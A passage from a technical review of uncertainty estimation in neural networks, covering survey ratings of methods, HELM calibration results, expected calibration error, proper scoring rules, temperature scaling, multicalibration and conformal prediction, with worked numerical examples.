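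Gillis and Trappenberg rate each method on how well it recognizes unfamiliar inputs and on its calibration. "High" means consistently comparable to deep ensembles on standard tests. "Medium" means worse than deep ensembles but clearly better than the confidence of an ordinary network, and "low" means near or below that confidence. They name the main source for each rating and mark the ratings that they inferred from a method's structure because direct tests were lacking. The last column sorts those sources into three kinds:

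| Method | Unfamiliar inputs | Calibration | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | Medium | Medium | Separate comparison |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Medium | Medium | Separate comparison |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Medium | Medium | Separate comparison |
| Last-layer Laplace | Low | Medium | Proposing paper |
| Deep ensemble | High | High | Separate comparisons |
| Anchored ensemble (members pulled toward random draws from the prior) | Medium–high | Medium–high | Inferred |
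| BatchEnsemble | Low | Low | Separate comparison |
| Snapshot ensemble (copies saved during one training run) | Medium | Medium | Inferred |
| SWAG, including several SWAG runs combined | Medium | Medium | Proposing paper |
| Sub-ensemble (members share some layers) | Medium | Medium | Inferred |
| Masksembles (dropout with a fixed set of patterns) | Medium | Medium | Proposing paper |
| Layer ensemble (variation within each layer) | Medium | Medium | Inferred |
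| Credal deep ensemble (members output probability ranges) | Medium-plus | Medium-plus | Proposing paper |
| SNGP | Medium–high | Medium–high | Proposing paper |
| DUQ, DDU and the related DUE | High | Medium–high | Proposing paper |
| Branching networks and last-layer ensembles (shared layers, several outputs) | Low–medium | Medium | Inferred |
| Evidential, prior and posterior networks | Medium–high | Medium | Proposing paper |

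Two further entries have no rating for unfamiliar inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg list the calibration of conformal prediction as "guaranteed" if new cases resemble the calibration data. They credit corrections applied after training, such as temperature scaling, with an improvement only on data like the training data.

Of the 17 rated rows, five are based on inference, seven mainly on a paper that proposed one of the methods in the row and whose authors had an interest in a good result, and only five on a separate comparison. Deep ensembles are also rated "high" partly by definition, because the scale uses them as its upper reference point. Gillis and Trappenberg acknowledge most of this. They caution that the underlying studies used different networks, datasets and kinds of shift, and they describe the ratings as indicative placements, not directly comparable measurements.

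Some ratings fit the evidence well. The "low" for last-layer Laplace on unfamiliar inputs agrees with Daxberger and colleagues' own results, in which the method barely changed the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images. Others are harder to accept:

- Markov chain Monte Carlo gets a "medium" for unfamiliar inputs, which by definition is below deep ensembles. The source for that row is the study by Izmailov and colleagues, where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo recognized house numbers somewhat better than the ensemble did.
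- A note describes credal deep ensembles as an improvement over ordinary deep ensembles, but their rating is lower. Gillis and Trappenberg may have marked them down for the lack of independent tests, which the same note mentions.
- Evidential, prior and posterior networks share a "medium–high" for unfamiliar inputs. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues found evidential deep learning and posterior networks among the worst methods at this task.
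- DUQ shares a "high" with DDU, although its training failed on three of the four tests by Postels and colleagues.

The table has no column for how well an estimate separates a model's wrong answers from its right ones, which premise 1 requires it to do. This omission could mislead a developer. DDU has the top rating for unfamiliar inputs, but its density score did slightly worse than chance at finding errors in the simulated drives that Postels and colleagues used.

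### Benchmark scores and avoided harm

The ratings can be no more reliable than the experiments behind them. Gawlikowski and colleagues found that researchers most commonly test their methods on regression, calibration, recognizing out-of-distribution inputs, and resisting adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool the network. Calibration and out-of-distribution tests usually used handwritten digits, CIFAR's small photographs, and house numbers. Researchers also used ImageNet fairly often, though less so for Bayesian networks. The list includes scans for diabetic eye disease, but the other data mostly show subjects where a mistake would do no harm.

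The results also depend on which methods are compared. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles were the most common baselines overall, but researchers tended to compare Bayesian networks with variational methods and single-network detectors with distance-based ones. A method can therefore look strong because the similar methods it was compared with are weak. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute much of the apparent advantage of ensembles to their extra training, and they recommend comparing methods at equal compute. They also recommend using several measures, including tests on shifted data, because good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behavior under shift.

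Better comparisons of this kind would still not test premise 4, that someone takes a safer action. He et al. list five ways to evaluate an uncertainty estimate: ECE, two variants of it, AUROC and the Brier score. A researcher can calculate all five from predictions and correct answers alone, so none of them measures whether a doctor changed a diagnosis or a driver braked.

The number of mistakes avoided depends on human reviewers as well as on the uncertainty estimate. Suppose a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, and a hospital can review the 1,000 most uncertain ones. If those include 60% of the errors, and the reviewers correct 70% of the errors they see, the hospital avoids 210 mistakes. A better estimate that places 65% of the errors among the reviewed cases raises this to about 228. Keeping the original estimate but helping the reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see raises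 it to 240. A survey of benchmark scores covers only the improvement from 60% to 65%. It also leaves out correct answers that the reviewers might overturn and how serious each mistake is.

Surveys are more informative about failure. If a method's estimates fail premise 1, even skilled reviewers cannot compensate. Surveys collect results from many laboratories, so they can identify such methods and show whether a success depends on one dataset. To show that an estimate prevents harm, researchers would have to compare outcomes with and without it in actual use. The tasks and measures that these surveys describe do not include such comparisons.

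### Calibration as a routine measurement

Surveys collect results that different researchers obtained under different conditions. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) instead tested 30 language models (networks that generate text) from 12 organizations under the same conditions in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). The benchmark has 42 scenarios, each a task with its own data, such as answering questions or detecting toxic comments. For 16 core scenarios, they aimed to measure calibration alongside accuracy, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They measured calibration in all but two of the 16, both summarization tasks.

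Calibration was measured by the expected calibration error (ECE) over ten groups of equal size, formed by sorting a model's answers by the probability it gave them. With 1,000 questions, each group has 100 answers. If the average probability in one group is 0.95 and 80 of its answers are right, the gap between probability and accuracy is 0.15.

Liang and colleagues also measured how accurate a model would be if it answered only the 10% of questions on which it was most confident, and its average accuracy over all answer rates. These two scores test the ordering that premise 1 requires, while the ECE tests premise 2. They note that many models give lower confidence to harder examples even when their probabilities are wrong.

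More accurate models were not always better calibrated. On OpenBookQA, a test of common sense, accuracy and calibration had a correlation above 0.8 across models. On HellaSwag, a similar test, accuracy and calibration error had a correlation above 0.85, so the more accurate models gave less trustworthy probabilities. Developers therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will be better calibrated, or that calibration on one task will carry over to a similar one.

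The wording and layout of the questions also affect the results. The language model OPT chose the right ending in HellaSwag 79.1% of the time when it scored each option separately, but only 30.2% of the time when the prompt listed all the options together after five worked examples. Liang and colleagues found that such choices significantly affected every measure, so a language model's ECE depends on how the questions are presented as well as on the model.

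Limited access also restricted what Liang and colleagues could measure. They reported no calibration results for AI21 Labs' models because the company's interface returned incorrect probabilities. They also could not run five other models on scenarios that need probabilities as well as text, such as HellaSwag. They did not test robustness to distribution shift, partly because that requires information about the training data. HELM's calibration results therefore offer little support for premise 3.

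HELM has since changed. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a lighter benchmark of general capabilities and noted that the original predated ChatGPT. The project continued to add leaderboards, including *HELM Arabic* (Stanford CRFM, 2025). By June 2026, the software's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* (Stanford CRFM), referred users to a maintenance-mode policy. The documentation lists efficiency, bias and toxicity as examples of measures beyond accuracy. Calibration is not among them, though the project may still measure it. The 2022 results remain good evidence that accuracy and calibration can diverge, but they are weak evidence of how well calibrated current models are.

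### Reliability before training

Uncertainty estimates deal with errors that a trained model is already prone to make. In *Advances, Challenges and Opportunities in Creating Data for Trustworthy AI* (2022), a perspective article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Weixin Liang and colleagues look for reliability earlier, in the data. They argue that automated tools can now build strong models for many applications, while data work is still largely manual and critically affects whether a model deserves trust. They divide this work into three stages: design, which includes deciding what to collect; "sculpting", which includes cleaning and labeling the examples and estimating each one's value; and evaluation.

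Before the Williston crash, for example, a team reviewing the camera software's reference images could have noticed that side views of vehicles were missing and added them, or restricted the system to roads without crossing traffic. An uncertainty estimate would have had to reveal the same gap while the car was moving.

Data design also determines what a calibration test can reveal. If a hospital's test set contains few patients from one group, the ECE can be low even though the model's confidence is badly wrong for that group. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues make the same point about accuracy, which can be high on average but low for a minority.

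However, better data cannot remove the need for an alarm. Gawlikowski and colleagues note that a network can learn to handle partly hidden objects if its training data include them. But they consider it difficult, if not impossible, to model every error that a shift in conditions can cause, and give motion noise as an example. Premise 3 is mostly about situations that a team did not think of and so could not collect data for.

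## Calibration: whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Premise 2 of the safety argument, that the value of an estimate has a known meaning, holds for a classifier's confidence if the classifier is calibrated. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ is the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ is the confidence. This covers only the answer the model chose. A stricter version applies the same test to every probability in the predictive distribution, including those of the classes that the model rejected.

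Calibration matters because it lets people use a probability in a decision without correcting it first. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If getting caught in the rain without one is nine times as bad as carrying one on a dry day, a person who knew the true chance of rain should carry it whenever that chance is at least 10%. They prove that the same rule is best for someone who has only a calibrated forecast. A calibrated forecast need not equal the true chance of rain on that day. Two perfectly calibrated forecasters can give 60% and 30% for the same afternoon, because each figure is an average over a different set of days.

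### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Imagine three models that answer the same 1,000 two-class questions. On 800 easy questions each model gets 792 right (99%), and on 200 hard ones it gets 108 right (54%), so all three have an accuracy of 90%. They differ only in their confidence:

- The constant model reports 0.9 for every question.
- The informative model reports 0.99 for the easy questions and 0.54 for the hard ones.
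- The overconfident model reports 0.999 for the easy questions and 0.95 for the hard ones.

The constant model is perfectly calibrated, but an operator with time to check 200 of its answers would have to choose them at random and would find about 20 of the 100 mistakes. With the informative model, the 200 least confident answers contain 92 of the mistakes. The overconfident model ranks the answers as well as the informative model does, but none of its stated confidences are below 0.9, so an operator who trusts them and checks only answers below that threshold would not check any.

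### Expected calibration error

Confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value, so researchers sort predictions into groups with similar confidence. For $n$ predictions in groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. It gets 48 of the 60 right, an accuracy of 0.8, and 26 of the 40, an accuracy of 0.65. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%. The model was overconfident on the 60 predictions and underconfident on the 40, but the ECE doesn't reflect this because it uses only the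 size of each gap.

The ECE also gives only a rough idea of how much harm the miscalibration could do. Gopalan and Hu consider people who take a model's probabilities at face value when making decisions with payoffs from 0 to 1. In the decision where this hurts them most, their average loss in payoff is between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. For an ECE of 0.08, that is between 0.0064 and 0.16.

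The ECE also depends on how the predictions are grouped. If all 100 predictions go into one group, the average confidence is 0.78, the accuracy is 0.74 and the ECE falls to 0.04, because the two errors partly cancel. Very small groups inflate the ECE, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. For a perfectly calibrated model that is right 80% of the time, the average gap is about 0.10 in a group of 10 predictions, compared with 0.01 in a group of 1,000.

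This bias can change which model appears better calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) shows that the error from small groups is larger for less accurate models. Among recalibrated versions of one image model, the more accurate versions had higher or lower ECE than the less accurate ones, depending on the number of groups.

Even without grouping, a tiny change in a model's predictions can make ECE jump. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, half the inputs are always positive and half are always negative. A model that gives every input a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero. If it instead gives the positive inputs 0.501 and the negative ones 0.499, its ECE is 0.499. Despite this large difference in ECE, an operator who trusts the probabilities would act almost the same way in both cases, treating outcomes that are certain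 as coin tosses.

Smoothed versions of ECE avoid such jumps. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) found in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that smoothed and grouped ECE were nearly identical on datasets of more than 100,000 examples, but on small datasets the choice between them could change which correction method looked best.

### Proper scoring rules

Researchers can avoid grouping altogether by scoring each prediction against what happened, with the Brier score or the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer). Both are proper scoring rules, which means that no forecaster can expect a better score by stating a probability other than the true one. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. The table gives the average penalty for different stated probabilities, with the log-likelihood negated so that lower is better in every column.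 Absolute error is one minus the probability given to the actual outcome:

| Stated probability | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | infinite | 0.30 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the expected Brier score and negative log-likelihood are lowest when the forecast is 0.7. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, because its expected value is lowest when the forecaster claims certainty.

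A proper score also rewards a model for telling easy cases from hard ones, which ECE does not. For the three imaginary models, the measures are:

| Model | ECE | AUROC for finding errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Informative | 0 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Overconfident | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The Brier score correctly puts the informative model ahead. It gives nearly the same value to the constant and overconfident models, although one fails premise 1 and the other fails premise 2, so a safety case needs separate measures of ranking and calibration. Noise in the data can also cause a poor Brier score. Gopalan and Hu explain that the expected squared error is the sum of the model's squared distance from the true probabilities and the noise that no model could remove.

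The measures can disagree on real tasks too. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) recalibrated nine models that detect diabetic eye disease. Their ECE fell on both test datasets, but one model's Brier score worsened slightly on one of them, from 0.180 to 0.190.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by a constant called the temperature, $T$. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. For example, logits of (4, 1, 0) give a top probability of 0.94. Dividing them by $T = 2$ gives (2, 0.5, 0), which lowers the top probability to 0.74 without changing the predicted class.

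To choose $T$, a developer runs the trained network on labeled examples held out from training and picks the value that gives the best log-likelihood. Suppose a two-class network gives its chosen class a logit 4 higher than the other on each of 100 such examples. Its confidence is then 0.98 on each. If it gets only 80 right, the best temperature is 2.9, because dividing 4 by 2.9 lowers the confidence to 0.80, which matches the accuracy.

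A single constant is much less likely to overfit than a whole network, but Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, identify a risk with small calibration sets. If the network makes no mistakes on the set, the best temperature is zero, which would make every answer completely certain. Forbidding temperatures below 1 prevents this, but it also prevents the method from correcting an underconfident network.

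In a two-class problem, temperature scaling can't change how answers rank by confidence. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found that a single temperature cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but left this ranking unchanged. With more classes, the ranking can change somewhat. Logits of (1, 0, −10) give a confidence of 0.73 and logits of (1.8, 0, 0) give 0.75, but at a temperature of 2 the order reverses, with confidences of 0.62 and 0.55. Still, the method has no information about which answers are wrong, so it mainly remedies failures of premise 2.

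### From overconfident to underconfident networks

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular in 2017. They tested image and text classifiers, and most had an ECE between 4% and 10% before correction. These are some of their results, with 15 groups:

| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 40 layers | 10.4% | 1.2% |
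| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Bird species | ResNet, 50 layers | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| House numbers | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| News articles by topic | Averaging network, 3 layers | 8.0% | 4.1% |

More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a whole matrix and adds a constant to each, raised the 110-layer network's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5% because it overfitted the calibration set. Guo and colleagues concluded that most of the miscalibration was an error in the overall scale of the logits. They also found that ECE was higher in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but they did not claim to have shown the cause.

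These results suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks grew. Four years later, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that the trend had not continued. Some of the most accurate families were also among the best calibrated, notably the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which do not use convolutions (small filters that slide across an image) as earlier networks did. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. The amount of pretraining data made little difference. One ResNet's ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85% whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues therefore suspect that architecture matters most, but they compared existing families that differ in many ways at once.

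They also asked whether a developer should prefer accuracy or calibration when a model can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. They compared two models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty as long as it declined no more than 70% of the cases. Small differences in ECE may therefore matter less for safety than the attention they receive suggests, at least under this simple penalty scheme.

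More recent networks are often underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was right on 86.2% of ImageNet images but had an ECE of 9.4%, mostly because its confidence was too low. A Vision Transformer with an accuracy of 81.8% had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer, so ConvNeXt's poor calibration was easy to correct. The paper lists architecture, pretraining and regularization as possible causes of the underconfidence but does not test them.

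Calibration results on medical images are mixed. The same study fine-tuned networks on four kinds of medical image and found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, and that recalibration helped less on three of the four than it had on ImageNet. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) found mild underconfidence in two networks that classify brain tumors. An average temperature of 0.62 lowered their ECE from about 7% to 2%. In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026), two transformers for cervical cell samples needed a temperature of about 0.25. This was the lowest value the search allowed, so the best value may have been lower.

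Correcting underconfidence raises the confidence of wrong answers as well as right ones, which is dangerous unless the new probabilities are accurate. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures below 1 on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. Confidence in wrong answers rose, while the ECE hardly changed.

All these figures assume that each input has one correct label. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared the model's probabilities with the spread of human answers on CIFAR-10 images, each labeled by about 50 people. A temperature fitted to single labels left the Brier score only 0.002 to 0.003 worse than one fitted to the human answers. On sentence pairs about which people often disagree, the difference was 0.045 to 0.134. Dogah attributes this larger difference to the single labels, but they are probably only part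 of the explanation. On some of these pairs, the single-label temperature left an ECE of up to 24% even against the majority label, which suggests that the test examples were also harder than the ones used to fit the temperature.

### Calibrated on average, wrong for a group

Suppose a diagnostic model reports a confidence of 0.9 for each of 1,000 patients and is correct for 900 of them. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though it is correct for only 25 of the 50 patients with an unusual medical history, because it is correct for 92% of the other 950. A doctor treating one of the 50 would rely on a stated 10% chance of error when the real figure is 50%.

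Hansen and colleagues measured such differences in a language model that detects toxic comments. Its overall ECE was 2.1%, but across subsets such as comments that mentioned a particular identity group, the worst ECE was 6.5%.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration as a remedy. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability of some event, such as the model's answer being right, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be a collection of groups. The model is multicalibrated if, up to a tolerance $\alpha$,

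$$\big|P(\text{event} \mid x \in S,\ f(x) = v) - v\big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ in } \mathcal{C} \text{ and every value } v$$

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated on every group in a chosen collection, with an exception for very small sets of cases. The groups may overlap, and they can include every combination of, say, four attributes. Checking only a few broad groups can miss errors within them. If a bank's model gives every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan, it is perfectly calibrated for that community, but it underestimates the chances of members who are more likely than average to repay. Multicalibration rules this out if the collection contains a group made up of those members.

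The original algorithm starts with any model and looks for a group and a predicted value where the gap is too large. It then shifts those predictions to close the gap and searches again. For the 50 patients, it would lower the confidence from 0.9 to 0.5. Closing a gap of size $\delta$ for a fraction $s$ of cases reduces the average squared error by $s\delta^2$, here 0.05 × 0.4² = 0.008. The squared error can't fall below zero, so the process must end. The same calculation shows why multicalibration doesn't have to make predictions less accurate.

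Multicalibration can lower accuracy in practice, because the algorithm needs examples that the model did not train on. Hansen and colleagues ran such algorithms more than 45,000 times on text, images and tables of personal data. For a neural network trained on mortgage records, the setting with the best worst-group calibration lowered accuracy by about 2%. On most of the tables, multicalibration helped neural networks little or not at all, because they were already about as well calibrated for each group as the algorithms could make them.

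The benefits were larger for images and text. For a Vision Transformer that detects cancer in tissue slides, the worst group's calibration error fell from 7% to 2%. But isotonic regression, a simpler method that ignores groups, sometimes did as well or better. It replaces each predicted probability with a value from a rising step function fitted to held-out data. On the toxic comments, it lowered the worst group's ECE from 6.5% to 3.2%, while the two multicalibration algorithms reached 4.7% and 4.3%. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying such ordinary methods first and then measuring the worst group's calibration error. Their experiments covered only two-class problems, and they expect problems with many classes to require far more data.

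Multicalibration can also miss groups that nobody thought to include. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) tries to find them by clustering the model's internal representations. No method can cover every group. Hansen and colleagues point out that the inputs a model gets wrong are also a group on which it is miscalibrated, and calibrating the model on that group could require making it a perfect predictor.

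## Conformal prediction: sets and intervals with a guaranteed coverage rate

Temperature scaling and similar corrections usually bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy, but nothing guarantees how close. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers or an interval instead of a single answer. It guarantees that the set or interval contains the truth at a rate the user chooses in advance, such as 90%, called the coverage. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the method over decades, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and colleagues with making it popular in the United States. Gillis and Trappenberg treat it as a complement to the methods in their survey. A developer can add it to any of them because it needs only a score for each possible answer.

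### From held-out cases to a set of answers

The version that practitioners use most is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook, present it in steps like these:

1. Hold out $n$ labeled cases that the model did not train on. These form the calibration set.
2. Choose a score $s(x, y)$ that is higher the worse an answer $y$ fits the model's output for the input $x$. For a classifier, this can be one minus the probability of the class. For a regression model, it can be the distance between $y$ and the prediction.
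3. Compute the score of the true answer for each held-out case, and sort the scores.
4. For an allowed error rate $\alpha$, take the score at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, counting from the smallest and rounding up. This is the threshold $\hat{q}$.
5. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at most $\hat{q}$.

With 99 held-out cases and an error allowance of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose the threshold is 0.92 for a camera system. The set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.08, so probabilities of 0.84 for "car", 0.11 for "truck" and 0.04 for "empty road" give the set {car, truck}. For a model that predicts distances, if the 90th smallest error is 3 meters, a prediction of 41 meters becomes an interval from 38 to 44 meters.

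If the position is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. This happens with fewer than 9 held-out cases at 90% coverage, and with fewer than 99 at 99%.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof requires one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from the same population are exchangeable.

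Take the 99 held-out scores and add the score of the new case's true answer, assuming no ties. Since every order is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest held-out score. That is the same as being among the 90 smallest of all 100 scores, because then at most 89 held-out scores lie below it. The probability is therefore 90/100. In general,

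$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) = \frac{\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil}{n+1}$$

where $C(X)$ is the set for a new input $X$ and $Y$ is the true answer. This value is at least $1-\alpha$ and exceeds it by less than $1/(n+1)$. Ties can only raise it.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. A bad model keeps the same coverage but produces larger sets. At 90% coverage, a classifier that gave random scores to ten classes would produce sets containing about nine of them on average.

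### One calibration set, many patients

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. A hospital usually calibrates once, with the patients it has, so the coverage of its sets is fixed and may be above or below 90%. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows that, for independent cases without ties, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ and $\alpha(n+1)$. With 99 cases, its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, and about 6% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is just under 1 point. A cautious hospital with 99 cases could use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. About 97% of calibration sets would then give coverage of at least 90%, but the prediction sets would be larger.

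More seriously, average coverage over new cases can hide low coverage for a small group, just as good overall calibration can hide errors for such a group. If the hospital's sets contain the right diagnosis for 90% of all patients, but for only half of the 5% who have a rare disease, the guarantee still holds. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme hypothetical example, in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

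In the hospital, a likely cause is that the classifier was trained on few examples of the rare disease and gives it a low probability even in patients who have it. These patients get high scores, but they are only 5% of the held-out cases, so they hardly affect the threshold.

The hospital can give each disease its own threshold. It then decides whether to include the rare disease in a new patient's set by comparing the patient's score for that disease only with the scores of held-out patients who had it. The proof now applies to each disease separately, so coverage is at least 90% even for patients with the rare one. But a disease with fewer than nine held-out cases gets an infinite threshold, which puts it in every patient's set. This would happen to the rare disease with 99 held-out patients, because only about five of them would have it. The hospital would need about 180 held-out patients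 to expect nine cases. The same approach works for age groups or wards if the hospital defines them beforehand.

### Coverage for every individual

Ideally, coverage would be 90% for each patient, whatever their age, blood pressure and other measurements. When these measurements vary continuously, no method can guarantee this for every possible population without returning useless sets. Barber and colleagues attribute this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman.

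The proof takes any patient description $x$ and any outcome $y$, and compares two populations. The second matches the real one, except that one patient in a billion has exactly the description $x$ and the outcome $y$. A calibration set of 99 patients would almost certainly contain no such patient, so no method could tell the two populations apart. In the second population, the guarantee requires the set at $x$ to include $y$ at least 90% of the time. The method must therefore include $y$ almost as often in the real population, and any shortfall from 90% shrinks to zero as the extra patient is made rarer. This holds for every $y$, so every possible outcome must be in the set at least 90% of the time. For a numerical outcome, the expected length of the interval is therefore infinite. A procedure that ignored the data, returning every possible outcome 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise,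 would also satisfy the guarantee.

Barber and colleagues also studied the weaker requirement of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A method can meet it by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall, because more than 5% misses in a group of that size would push the overall miss rate above 0.5%. The intervals would be very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. A guarantee is feasible for a limited collection of groups, such as groups of similar patients. Multicalibration limits its task in the same way. These impossibility results apply to methods that assume nothing about the population. If outcomes change smoothly with the measurements, coverage for individuals can approach the target as the data grow, but a hospital cannot confirm the smoothness from a finite sample.

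### Intervals that widen where errors are larger

Split conformal prediction gives every interval the same width when the score is the prediction error. For example, a distance estimate gets plus or minus 3 meters in both clear daylight and fog. The width has a known meaning, as premise 2 requires, but it does not satisfy premise 1 because it cannot show which predictions are more likely to be badly wrong.

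In *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) train a network to predict two quantiles of the outcome instead of its mean. For a 90% interval, these are the values that the outcome should fall below 5% and 95% of the time. They train the network with the pinball loss, which penalizes high and low predictions unequally. For the 5% quantile, it penalizes a prediction that is too high 19 times as much per unit of error as one that is too low, so the loss is smallest when 5% of outcomes lie below the prediction.

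The network's own interval, from $\hat{l}(x)$ to $\hat{u}(x)$, can adapt to each input but carries no guarantee. The conformal step corrects it with the score

$$s(x, y) = \max\big(\hat{l}(x) - y,\; y - \hat{u}(x)\big)$$

which is positive if the truth lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. The procedure then moves both ends outward by the threshold $\hat{q}$. If the network predicts 38 to 44 meters and the threshold is 1.5, the corrected interval is 36.5 to 45.5. If the threshold is −0.5, the interval shrinks to 38.5 to 43.5.

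Romano and colleagues compared methods on 11 regression datasets, with a target of 90%. These are the averages for neural networks, with outcomes rescaled so that lengths are comparable:

| Method | Interval length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Conformal, width scaled by predicted error | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| Quantile network without correction | 1.49 | 88.51% |
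| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.05% |

Scaling the width by a predicted error works less well because the model learns those errors from its training examples, where they tend to be smaller than on new cases. The uncorrected quantile network came close to the target here, but Romano and colleagues cite other work in which such networks had a 95% target and their coverage ranged from 95% to well below 50%, depending on their settings.

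### Limits on other kinds of error

For some tasks, whether a set contains the whole truth is the wrong measure. A program that outlines polyps (growths in the gut) marks many pixels in each image, and a doctor may care about how much of the polyp it misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the guarantee to any bounded loss that never rises as the set grows. A setting $\lambda$ controls how many pixels the program marks, and the procedure picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

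$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the held-out images, $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\alpha$ is now the limit on the average loss. The second term accounts for the possibility that the new image has the largest possible loss. With 99 held-out images, a limit of 10% and a largest possible loss of 1, the average loss on the held-out images can be at most 9.1%.

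In a test with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels missed per image, the program missed an average of 9.87%. The limit applies only to the average, so a program that outlined nine polyps perfectly and missed the tenth completely would also meet it. A hospital concerned about missing whole polyps would have to define the loss by the number of polyps missed.

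The error rate among the answers that a model chooses to give does not satisfy the condition on the loss. Suppose 100 answers have a confidence above 0.8 and 10 of them are wrong, while 50 have a confidence above 0.9 and 6 of those are wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the error rate from 10% to 12%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that an approximate guarantee is still possible if removing one held-out case hardly changes the threshold. For a model that may abstain, the limit on the error rate loosens by

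$$\frac{2\max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)\;\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

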